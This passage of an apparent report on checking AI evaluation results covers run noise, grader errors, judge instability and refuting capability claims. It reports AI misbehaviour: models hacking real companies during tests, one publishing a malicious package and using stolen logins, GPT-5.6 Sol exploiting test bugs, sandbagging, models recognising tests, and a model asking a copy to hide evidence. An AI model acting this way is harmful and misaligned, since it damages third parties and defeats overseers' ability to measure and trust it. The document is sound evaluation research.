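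The external run log described earlier is a better defence, because it would contain five sets of entries for one reported score. An evaluator could also commit in advance to reporting the average of all five runs, which would be less noisy.

Choosing the worst attempt on each task separately would have a much larger effect. In the running example, the model would pass only about 3 or 4 of the 114 uncertain tasks on all five attempts, and the score would fall to 32%. A single re-run would probably expose a gap this large. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a similar gap for DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

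For a dangerous capability, the 52.9% may be the most relevant of these numbers, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost per success, since even a low success rate matters if an attacker can afford enough attempts. A challenger might accept every mark in a report and still object that the report used the wrong measure.

### What another run costs

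Repeating the test narrows the tolerance. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents' true scores 80% of the time takes about nine runs of each agent. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each, and a 5-point difference takes two.

In a dispute, the number of runs the evaluator does matters as much as the number the challenger does. If a single run has a standard error of 1.5 points and the evaluator reports only one run, the tolerance can't fall below 2.9 points, however many times the challenger re-runs the evaluation. If both sides average nine runs, the tolerance falls to 1.4 points.

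The cost depends mainly on how long the agent works:

- *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a related test, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.
- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 agent evaluations on a public leaderboard, or about $190 each.
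- *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) paid about $115 for 156 attempts at command-line tasks. The median cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, depending on the agent.

At those median prices, one run of 512 tasks would cost roughly $225 to $1,265, and nine runs $2,000 to $11,400. A government institute or a developer could easily pay that. Long hacking tasks would cost far more. At the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small Llama model, 512 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $61,000, and nine such runs would cost over half a million dollars. A leading model would cost much more per token.

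### Checking a few entries at random

A referee can avoid repeating everything by choosing entries at random and checking only those. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the referee makes *m* random checks, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

With *f* at 5%, 59 checks give a 95% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of entries, so a report with 50,000 tasks would need no more checks than one with 512.

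| Share of entries that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

To change the score by 30 passes, an evaluator would have to falsify 5.9% of the 512 entries, and a referee who checked 59 entries would catch this about 97% of the time. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry, the referee would have to check 487 different entries. The evaluator must also commit to every entry before the referee picks which to check. Otherwise, it could correct those entries first.

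The formula assumes that the referee can judge each entry on its own. The referee can do this by replaying a run, if the arithmetic is repeatable, or by re-running a simple grading program on a stored answer, but not by making a fresh attempt at the task. If the referee made 59 fresh attempts at tasks from the honest report with 114 uncertain tasks, six or seven would get a different mark from the one recorded, but none of these differences would show that an entry was false.

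### Tasks that change after the first run

An agent's environment is everything it can act on, such as files, programs, websites and other computers. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. People and AI models reviewed the tasks before release, and testers tried to exploit them. Even so, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found problems in 28 of the tasks within months (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Changes in outside software, online services or web pages caused problems in 12 of those 28. In a later re-run, even a perfect copy of the original agent could fail these 12 tasks.

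The researchers repaired all 28 tasks and released version 2.1, on which some scores rose by more than 10 points. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, with further fixes, new limits on time and memory, and fewer tasks. These changes improve the benchmark, but a challenger who downloads the current version is running a different test from the one in an older report. The earlier commitment to exact task files would reveal the difference, although it can't restore a deleted web page.

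The computer that runs the tasks also affects the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model and harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without resource limits than under strict ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. With very generous limits, the agent could also install large software packages and use approaches that would otherwise have run out of memory. That 6-point difference equals the whole tolerance from the simple calculation above, so the evaluator's commitment should include the memory and processor limits as well as the token budget. It should also state whether the system stops a program as soon as it exceeds a limit or allows brief spikes.

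Time limits cause a similar problem. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts in version 2.1 ran out of time, so a model that answers more slowly during a re-run may fail tasks it once passed. Anthropic's engineers have seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when it is busy, though they haven't measured the effect formally. They point out that a developer can reserve hardware to avoid this, but an outside evaluator can't easily do so.

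On harder tasks, results can differ even more between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who saw only one attempt by each model could have ranked either one higher.

### Test agents on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 recorded runs and later published a longer assessment that added a fourth. These runs show why some environments cannot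 be restored.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company. Its login details leaked to the model, and the model used them to enter the company's database. To repeat the run under the same conditions, a checker would have to attack the same companies again, and would need PyPI to accept the package, the companies to install it, and the stolen login to still work.

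In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model deleted a user's account. It also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the company's system, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. The runs may therefore have affected one another, but the formulas above assume that runs are independent.

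The environment also changed with time. A third model, an internal research prototype, was attacking a test machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for its target on the internet and broke into unrelated systems, but eventually recognised a real company and stopped. The July report presented this as encouraging, while warning that three isolated incidents were weak evidence. When Anthropic later restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts. A replay could have confirmed that the model stopped, but new attempts were needed to show that stopping was probably unusual.

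Even the 5.5% is uncertain, because Anthropic couldn't restore the original systems and had another Claude model invent the tool responses instead. Anthropic acknowledges that these responses cannot perfectly reproduce the environment.

The transcripts also contained evidence that one statement about the test, that the agents had no internet access, was false. A challenger could have disproved it by reading the right transcript, without rerunning anything. But a spot check would almost certainly have missed the evidence. The July review found the break-ins in only six of the 141,006 runs, so a referee would have needed to check about 55,000 random runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Anthropic used automated searches, and its first one missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

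### Freezing the environment

One reply is that evaluators should design tests they can restore. If the target is a sealed-off computer, the evaluator can save a complete copy of it before the run and commit to the copy's fingerprint. The copy can include software packages. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that storing the developer's own copies of the outside software needed by seven Terminal-Bench tasks greatly reduced failures caused by download limits. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by generating whole artificial workplaces from a seed.

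The dispute game could work on an agent's transcript if the environment is frozen. This is an inference, since none of these projects has built such a procedure. The two sides would search for the first turn at which their replays differ. If the difference is in the model's text, they would continue the search inside the neural network. If it is in a tool's response, the referee would restore the computer to its state just before the command and run the command again. The restored computer would also need a controlled clock and fixed random numbers, because otherwise two honest runs of the same command could give different results.

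Storing only the tool responses takes less space than saving a copy of the target machine, but it proves less. Suppose an evaluator invents an error message saying the machine is unreachable, and the model gives up. A replay with the stored responses would confirm that the model gives up when it receives that message, but it wouldn't show whether the machine had really been unreachable. A challenger could check that with a saved copy of the machine.

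Stored responses are also of little use for a fresh run. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. After that, the agent may issue commands that the original agent never tried, and the evaluator has no stored responses to those. A saved copy of the computer can respond to any command, but only if the copy includes everything the agent might contact.

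The main drawback of freezing is that it makes the test less realistic. An agent that can break into a frozen network of old software may fail against an updated one, and the reverse is also possible. Some evaluators want to know what a model would do on the live internet, which they can't freeze because no evaluator can save a copy of the whole thing. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

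A model may also behave differently if it recognises that its environment is artificial. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking incidents and ran each of several models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to real systems, even if someone else could reproduce them exactly.

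## Who decides the last step: answer keys, graders and judgement

Two sides can replay a run exactly, agree on every command in the transcript, and still disagree about whether the model solved the task. A dispute over an ordinary program ends with one instruction that the referee can execute, but a dispute over a grade ends with a stored answer, a grading program or someone's opinion, any of which can be wrong.

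### One look at the true answer

In theory, a referee may need to obtain only one correct answer. *Refereed Learning* considers a referee who wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate, but who can only send them questions and read their answers. Correct answers are expensive. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction can mean making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. Two advisers, called provers, help the referee. One is honest, but the referee doesn't know which.

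Let *f* be the function that gives the correct answer to every question. A model's loss is the probability that its answer differs from *f* on a question drawn at random from an agreed distribution. A procedure is an (*α*, *η*, *β*)-refereed learning protocol if, with probability at least 1 − *β*, the model it selects satisfies

loss of the selected model ≤ *α* · (loss of the better model) + *η*,

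whichever adviser is honest and whatever the other one does. The referee thus tolerates a ratio *α*, a fixed margin *η* and a failure rate *β*.

The main theorem is that, for any *ε* above zero, a protocol exists with *α* = 1 + *ε* and *η* = 0. If the better model is wrong on one question in a million and *ε* is 0.1, the referee will, with high probability, pick a model that is wrong on at most 1.1 questions in a million. The referee's work grows only as a fixed power of the length of a question, and roughly as (1 + 1/*ε*)². With a single untrusted adviser, it would have to look up the correct answer to almost every possible question to do as well. The guarantee is weaker when some wrong answers are worse than others, as the selected model's loss may then be slightly more than three times the better one's.

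The protocol concentrates on the questions where the models disagree, because the others add equally to both models' losses. Suppose there are about a million yes-or-no questions, each 20 bits long, and the models disagree on 120, with one model wrong on 40 of these and the other on 80. A referee drawing questions at random would find a disagreement only once in about 8,700 tries, so the advisers find them instead. The referee confirms that there are 120, using the same method of checking sums that settled the tally of 217. It then picks random numbers between 1 and 120, asks for the questions at those places in the list, and checks that each question belongs there, so a dishonest adviser can't influence which questions are sampled. With a sample of 25 questions, the more accurate model wins about 96% of the time.

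The referee still needs the correct answers to those 25 questions, so it asks both advisers, who in this version can look up the truth. If they agree, the answer must be right, because one of them is honest. The first time they differ, the referee looks up the answer, learns which adviser lied, and relies on the other from then on.

This last step works only if the source of truth always gives the same answer to the same question. An AI grader that might mark the same transcript differently tomorrow could wrongly identify the honest adviser as the liar.

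### What the single look depends on

The referee must be able to choose which answer it looks up. Suppose instead that it can only receive random questions with their correct answers, and the two models differ on just one question, which comes up with probability *η*. A dishonest adviser can then behave exactly as an honest one would if the worse model were perfect, and nothing contradicts it until the referee happens to receive that question. The researchers prove that, even with two advisers, the referee therefore needs a number of samples proportional to 1/*η*, which is in the thousands if the question comes up once in a thousand draws.

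The same bound applies if the referee can look up any answer but knows the distribution of questions only from samples. A fixed list of 512 tasks avoids this problem, because every task counts equally. But nobody can state how often each possible task will come up in real use, so the protocol could show which of two models is better on the list, but not in general.

If the advisers don't already know where the models disagree, they may also have to try every question, and there can be impossibly many. A million is manageable, but a 50-character prompt takes up 400 bits in a common text format, which allows more than 10^120 combinations. Reading the models' code doesn't help in general. The researchers show that advisers who could always find the better model quickly could also quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once.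 Nobody knows a fast general method for that. The work becomes manageable if each model's answer depends on only a few known parts of the question, or if the referee accepts a margin *η* above zero and the advisers examine a random sample.

The idea fits a dispute over marks better than one over models, because a score sheet is much smaller than a model. This application is an inference; the researchers don't propose it. The evaluator's 512 marks and the challenger's 512 marks replace the two models, and *f* gives the correct mark for each transcript. If the two sides disagree on 30 transcripts, finding those 30 takes no effort, and a referee who could look up the correct mark for one of them would know whom to believe about the other 29.

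That conclusion assumes the honest side makes no mistakes. In practice an honest evaluator will have misjudged some transcripts, and a referee who happened to look up one of those would wrongly dismiss the whole score sheet. Looking up the correct marks for a random sample of the 30 would be safer, but both methods need someone to supply correct marks.

### Thirteen hours or six

METR's revision of its GPT-5.4 result shows how much a result can depend on how runs are marked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measure, the 50% time horizon, as the task length at which a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

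This figure fell from about 13 hours to about 6 for GPT-5.4 when human reviewers disqualified successes achieved by exploiting the test. Both calculations used the same transcripts and the same curve-fitting method. If a challenger had replayed every run and every automatic grader before the review, a perfect match would have confirmed the 13 hours.

METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on the final marks. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A run with a successful exploit still counts as a pass if nobody flags it, so an outside challenger could help by finding runs the evaluator missed. OpenAI recommends that reports identify the successes that reviewers disqualified, give the reasons, and show how much the result depends on those decisions. This would also give a challenger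 specific decisions to contest.

The problem became worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
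| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures is METR's standard method, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks that provided much of the information, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure a time horizon above 16 hours.

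An evaluator could commit to one row of this table before the first run, as it would to an averaging rule, and a referee could enforce the choice. But the referee would still have to decide which runs contained cheating, because no evaluator can list every trick in advance and rule on each one. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Some cases are clear, such as when GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Others depend on how a reader interprets the instructions. METR believes that the exact wording of the task and of the harness prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

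### A grader that works as written

Bisection can settle whether a grading program marked a run as failed, because running the program is a computation. Whether the model actually failed the task also depends on the program being right, and grading programs are often wrong.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) compared official automatic marks with human ones on four families of tool-calling tests, in which a model completes a task by using software functions, such as one that cancels a booking. Three experts read the full record of each of 496 runs, including the tool calls, their results and any changes to stored data, and settled disagreements among themselves. Their verdict differed from the automatic mark on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

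| Benchmark | Main method of marking | Runs reviewed | Marks the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Program checks the database and the agent's messages | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | AI model checks the answer against a list of claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program compares tool calls and the final state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | AI model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

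In one τ²-Bench task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The remaining flights cost $402 and $306. The agent took all five expected actions, left the database in the expected state and answered $708. It failed because the grading program required the text "1628" in its final message, a total that wrongly included the reservations the customer was cancelling.

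If the agent's developer challenged this mark, both sides would agree on the transcript, so the dispute would quickly reach the grading program. The referee would search the final message for "1628", fail to find it and rule for the evaluator. The procedure would uphold a wrong mark even though every part of it had worked.

A grader can also pass an agent that should have failed. In another task, the customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns, which left the database unchanged. The grader's expected result was an unchanged database, and it had no rule requiring the returns, so the agent passed.

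A high rate of grading errors may not change the score much, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. The experts found that τ²-Bench had wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. Correcting all eleven would raise the score by five runs out of 112, or 4.5 percentage points. In a test for dangerous abilities, wrong fails are more worrying than wrong passes because they make a model look safer than it is.

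The audit covers only two AI models, one on τ²-Bench and the other on the remaining three benchmarks, and it treats the experts' verdict as correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues also introduce a rival benchmark in the same paper, so they had some reason to look hard for faults in the existing ones. But the flight example needs no special expertise to check, and OpenAI's playbook treats wrong answer keys as a standard risk.

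An evaluator should therefore commit in advance to both the answer key and a rule for correcting it. Suppose the key is wrong for ten of the 512 tasks in the running example, and the model's correct answers to all ten were marked wrong. Re-marking those tasks would raise the score from 42.4% to 44.3%, while dropping them would raise it to 43.2%. The difference is small here, but a party that could choose the rule afterwards would choose the one that suited it.

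### Replaying a verdict without checking it

An experiment with EnvOS, the system that generates artificial workplaces, shows that a re-run can even repeat a verdict without checking the evidence for it. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the location changes after the agent first sees it. Kadu and colleagues tested whether their checkers would notice a corrupted record of such a run.

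GPT-6 prepared 28 archived runs. Ten were valid, and 18 contained a planted fault, such as a duplicate booking or a location that changed before the agent had seen the original. GPT-6 also wrote the verdict that each checker should give. These expected verdicts were sealed with a hash, and the checkers then ran once.

| Checker | How it works | Expected verdicts met |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | Works out the result afresh from the archived evidence | 28 of 28 |
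| Validity checker | Applies the rules for a valid run to the raw logs | 24 of 28 |
| Evaluator replay | Runs the original evaluator on the archive | 10 of 28 |

The replay accepted all ten valid runs and rejected none of the 18 faulty ones. It recalculated some of the evaluator's checks, but it copied the archived statements that the run was valid and that the agent had met the success conditions. The planted faults did not change those statements, so the replay returned the archived verdict every time.

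A dispute procedure could easily contain the same mistake. If an evaluator commits to an archive that includes the evaluator's own intermediate judgements, and the agreed grading program reads those judgements, any number of challengers can re-run the program without finding an error. The final step should start from the raw logs and the saved state of the computer.

The outcome scorer's perfect score means less than it seems to, because each checker was compared with expected verdicts that covered only what it was built to assess. The outcome scorer therefore didn't have to detect that an event had happened at the wrong time. In a separate challenge, whose designer saw the rules but not the code, the outcome scorer alone caught only 10 of 26 faulty runs. The full set of checkers caught 24 and gave no verdict on the other two.

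Kadu and colleagues do not call the result of the sealed test blind validation, because GPT-6 could read all of their code while it planted the faults. They also note that the test covers a single family of tasks and doesn't show that the checkers are correct in general. The same team wrote all three checkers, and the validity checker missed four faults, including a booking that the agent made before the location had changed.

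The checkers did worst when someone else built the whole test. A Gemini agent designed a third set of cases and wrote the program that created them, working only from the rules, the data format and copies of 15 archived runs. The checkers caught 25 of 39 faulty runs, counted 12 as clean, and rejected three of 16 valid ones. Sealing the answer key stopped anyone from changing it but didn't make both sides accept it. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts, though they kept the original scoring as the headline result.

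### Putting people on the last step

A referee can ask qualified people to mark the disputed run. This would have corrected the flight example in minutes, and METR relies on human reviewers for the same reason. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts took 89 hours in total, about 11 minutes per run, so re-marking all 512 runs in the example would take about 92 hours of work. Transcripts of long hacking attempts would take much longer to read.

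Re-marking only a sample of runs saves less work than one might expect. Suppose the experts would change 18.5% of the marks, about equally in both directions. After re-marking 100 random runs, the referee would know the corrected score only to within about 8 percentage points. Getting to within 3 points would require re-marking about 310 runs. If the complaint is that the grading was poor throughout, it makes sense to re-mark every run.

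Bisection works badly for such a complaint. It would leave the experts with one transcript, selected because the two sides disagree about it. Disputed transcripts are probably harder to judge than average, so the experts' ordinary accuracy would overstate their reliability on the one that decides the dispute.

A panel can be more accurate than a single expert. If each member is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five 94%. But experts often make the same mistakes. Five experts who all receive the same wrong answer key, or who all miss the same exploit, are little better than one. On a misleading case where each member has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time.

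Each member of TAO's committee can run the calculation they vote on, so a careful member has no reason to get it wrong. But five careful members of a marking panel can still split three to two over whether a shortcut was cheating, so a dispute procedure needs a rule for split votes. For example, it could let the original mark stand unless four of the five reject it, or it could record the run as contested and report the score under each judgement. The second rule is closer to what METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't produce a single winner, but readers learn more from it than from a narrow vote.

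### AI graders as referees

AI graders are cheaper than experts and can read a long transcript in minutes, but they can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 tasks in LiveMCPBench 23 times in the same configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. By default, the software has one AI model write new marking criteria for each task on every run and then has a model apply them, so the same behaviour can face a stricter standard in one run than in another.

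The experiment doesn't show how much of the spread came from the grader, because the agent also started afresh each time. With 95 independent tasks and an average score of 69.4%, the simple formula for the standard error gives 4.7 points. Across 23 runs, an error of that size would typically produce a spread of about 18 points, close to the 18.9 observed. Repeated runs of the same tasks usually vary less than the formula predicts, so the grader probably contributed something. Measuring its share would require grading the same transcripts repeatedly.

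*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) used a wargame to measure a judge's inconsistency separately. Wargames have no answer key either, so an umpire has to rule on whether each move succeeds. Here, a player stated the odds of success, the umpire turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed for 378 moves from nine games and changed only the umpire, so any change in an outcome came from the ruling.

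How much freedom the AI judge had affected outcomes more than which of the two models did the judging. When the judge started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, rerunning the same judge changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When the judge set the number on its own, a rerun changed 14% to 16%. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same judge did, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

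If a grader for AI evaluations were as unstable as the unconstrained judge, a losing party would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting a different ruling by asking the same judge again. The target numbers behind those rulings vary even more, because a changed target alters the outcome only if the die lands between the old number and the new one. Epstein hasn't tested whether marking AI transcripts behaves like umpiring a wargame, and describes the link as an argument, not a result. The study measures only how stable the rulings are, not whether they are right.

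Fixing the judge's seed would let anyone reproduce the ruling, as with Gensyn's Judge, but it would only hide the instability, because another seed might still have given the opposite ruling. A referee would learn more from running the judge 20 times with different seeds. A 20–0 result is reasonable grounds for a decision, but if the result is 11–9, the case should go to a person.

Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges, which changed 40 of the 378 outcomes reached under the rulebook. The number of successes moved by only 8, so 24 changes must have gone one way and 16 the other. A party whose case depended on a single ruling would face about a one-in-nine chance that the two methods disagreed. A reader could miss this by looking only at the overall success rate, which shifted by about two points. The panel also recorded how far apart its members were, but this did not help identify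 which rulings were fragile.

One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often it appeared. Epstein recommends stating how many rulings lie behind each conclusion. Similar counts would help readers of evaluation reports, because a handful of long tasks can determine a time horizon.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, gives the AI grader a smaller role. Programs first check facts about the final state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the event. An AI model judges only matters like the quality of a message, and it can't overrule a failed check. A challenger can therefore reproduce and dispute more of the final marks. The official marks matched the experts' verdicts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), but the comparison with the four audited benchmarks is suggestive at best because the tasks differ.

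In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts passed. The overall score was 82.4% according to the benchmark and 86.9% according to the experts. Someone choosing a business assistant may like a strict grader, but a regulator reading that a model lacks a dangerous ability should prefer one that errs toward passing runs, or at least have people review the failed runs.

### Voting on disputed facts

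Some blockchain applications depend on facts that no program can compute, such as whether a politician signed an agreement before a deadline. UMA, a system that supplies such facts, uses optimistic verification. A disputed answer can go to a vote of UMA's token holders. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and those who don't can lose a little of their stake.

These incentives reward voters for predicting how others will vote, which amounts to finding the truth only if everyone expects the truth to win. In March 2025, UMA's voters decided a bet on the prediction market Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They ruled that it had, although the two countries had not signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds. Critics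 blamed a single large token holder. Even without one, weighting votes by wealth gives the most say to people who may have bet on the outcome.

Kleros, another such system, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury. Random selection makes it harder to bribe jurors before the draw, and appeals make it more expensive to buy a final ruling. But jurors earn money by agreeing with the majority, so they have little reason to defend an unpopular reading of a difficult transcript.

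In EigenLayer, a system in which people stake tokens to guarantee services, a fault is "intersubjective" if all reasonable observers would recognise it but no program can prove it. A challenger can respond to such a fault by creating a second version of the token in which the accused parties have lost their stake. Each user then decides which version to accept. The wrong total in the flight task would be an intersubjective fault, since anyone who reads the request can see that the total shouldn't include the cancelled flights. But informed people often disagree about whether an unusual strategy counts as cheating. Those cases wouldn't qualify, and splitting the token wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

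A more basic problem with open voting on evaluation reports is that voters have to read the evidence, and an evaluator can't show a transcript about breaking into networks to thousands of anonymous token holders. A regulator could instead keep a list of cleared reviewers and draw a few at random once a dispute begins, with a larger panel for appeals. This would keep the useful parts of Kleros without the token. Paying reviewers a fixed fee would also be better, so that none of them earns more by voting with the others.

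## Claims with no last step: missing capabilities and adequate testing

Reviewers could agree on all 512 marks and still disagree about whether the model lacks a dangerous capability. The claim that it lacks one also covers attempts nobody made, so the evaluator's transcripts can't prove it. The evidence a challenger needs depends on what would show a conclusion to be false. The classification below is an inference from the dispute procedures described above.

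| Conclusion | What would refute it | What it means if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Proof that the recorded success was invalid | The success is still on record |
| The model cannot do X | One valid success | Perhaps nobody tried hard enough |
| The safeguard holds | One successful attack | Perhaps nobody tried hard enough |
| The model does X less than 5% of the time | Too many successes in fresh attempts | Depends on how many attempts people made |
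| We found no evidence of X | Evidence of X in the evaluator's own files | Little about X itself |
| Elicitation was adequate | No agreed test | Little |

Evaluators often cautiously write "we found no evidence". For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. (Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend.) If someone caught the model scheming next month, that statement would still be true, because it describes a search that has already ended.

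### One success is enough

Suppose a report concludes that a model cannot complete a certain simulated attack. A challenger runs the model, the attack succeeds, and the challenger sends the transcript to the referee, who restores the target machine and replays the commands. If the attack works again, the report is wrong, and the referee has settled the dispute without anyone dividing it into smaller steps. An evaluator who suspects a forged transcript or a cheating model can dispute the success, but the two sides then swap roles, and the evaluator has to find the bad step.

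OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a refutation of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping hackers. After six hours of expert work, AISI had a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The jailbreak therefore refuted only the claim about the earlier version, and the claim about the final version remained open. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside tests, but a new attack might still work.

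A lack of successes is much weaker evidence. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, three attempts would all fail 73% of the time, and even ten would all fail 35% of the time.

A true conclusion can also go out of date even if no new product is released. AISI reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. This doesn't refute a report on the earlier checkpoint, but a reader who knows the model only by name could easily rely on the old report.

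### Scores that keep rising

An evaluator whose model failed will usually say that it tested the model adequately. A challenger can reply that the evaluator should have allowed more tokens, and can say the same about any larger budget, so neither side can name a budget that would settle the dispute. AISI's hacking test, for example, stopped at 100 million tokens with the score still rising.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds the same pattern across several kinds of task. About 8% of its short hacking tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported, accurately, that every model failed it. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the latest models could complete hacking tasks that would take a person roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. Raising the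 budget to 50 million increased that length to roughly 14 hours.

The number of tokens a task needs is roughly proportional to the time a person would take to do it, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a budget that was adequate last year may be too small now.

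Scores that level off as a model gets more tokens would be better evidence than any single score. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it gets more tokens. An evaluator could then claim that a model solved no additional tasks with double the budget, and a challenger could check this by repeating the test at both budgets.

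But the curve may be flat only because of the harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as the record of the run grows. Without compaction, the score might have levelled off early and been mistaken for the model's limit.

It seems reasonable to require a challenger who objects to the elicitation to produce a success that the evaluator missed, since objections could otherwise continue forever. But OpenAI treats avoidable weak elicitation as a measurement failure in its own right, and under this rule an evaluator's elicitation could be avoidably weak for months before anyone could afford the run that proved it.

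### When the model recognises the test

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by making it appear that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, sometimes explicitly mentioning a sandbagging test. Such signs appeared in 0% of the samples when the model had no incentive to fail.

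GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored well because it doesn't sandbag, or because it recognised the test and behaved well in response. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, an earlier model, did sandbag to keep its capabilities.

The model got only 0.4% of questions wrong overall. If each sample was one question, it answered at least 99% correctly even among the 48% of samples without clear signs that it suspected a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

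Re-running the test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it repeats the clues along with the questions. Even a perfect replay would show only that the model behaves this way on this test. A challenger could write more realistic scenarios, but if the model behaved well in those too, the same doubt would remain.

METR expects the problem to get worse. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR concluded that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

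### Splitting an argument

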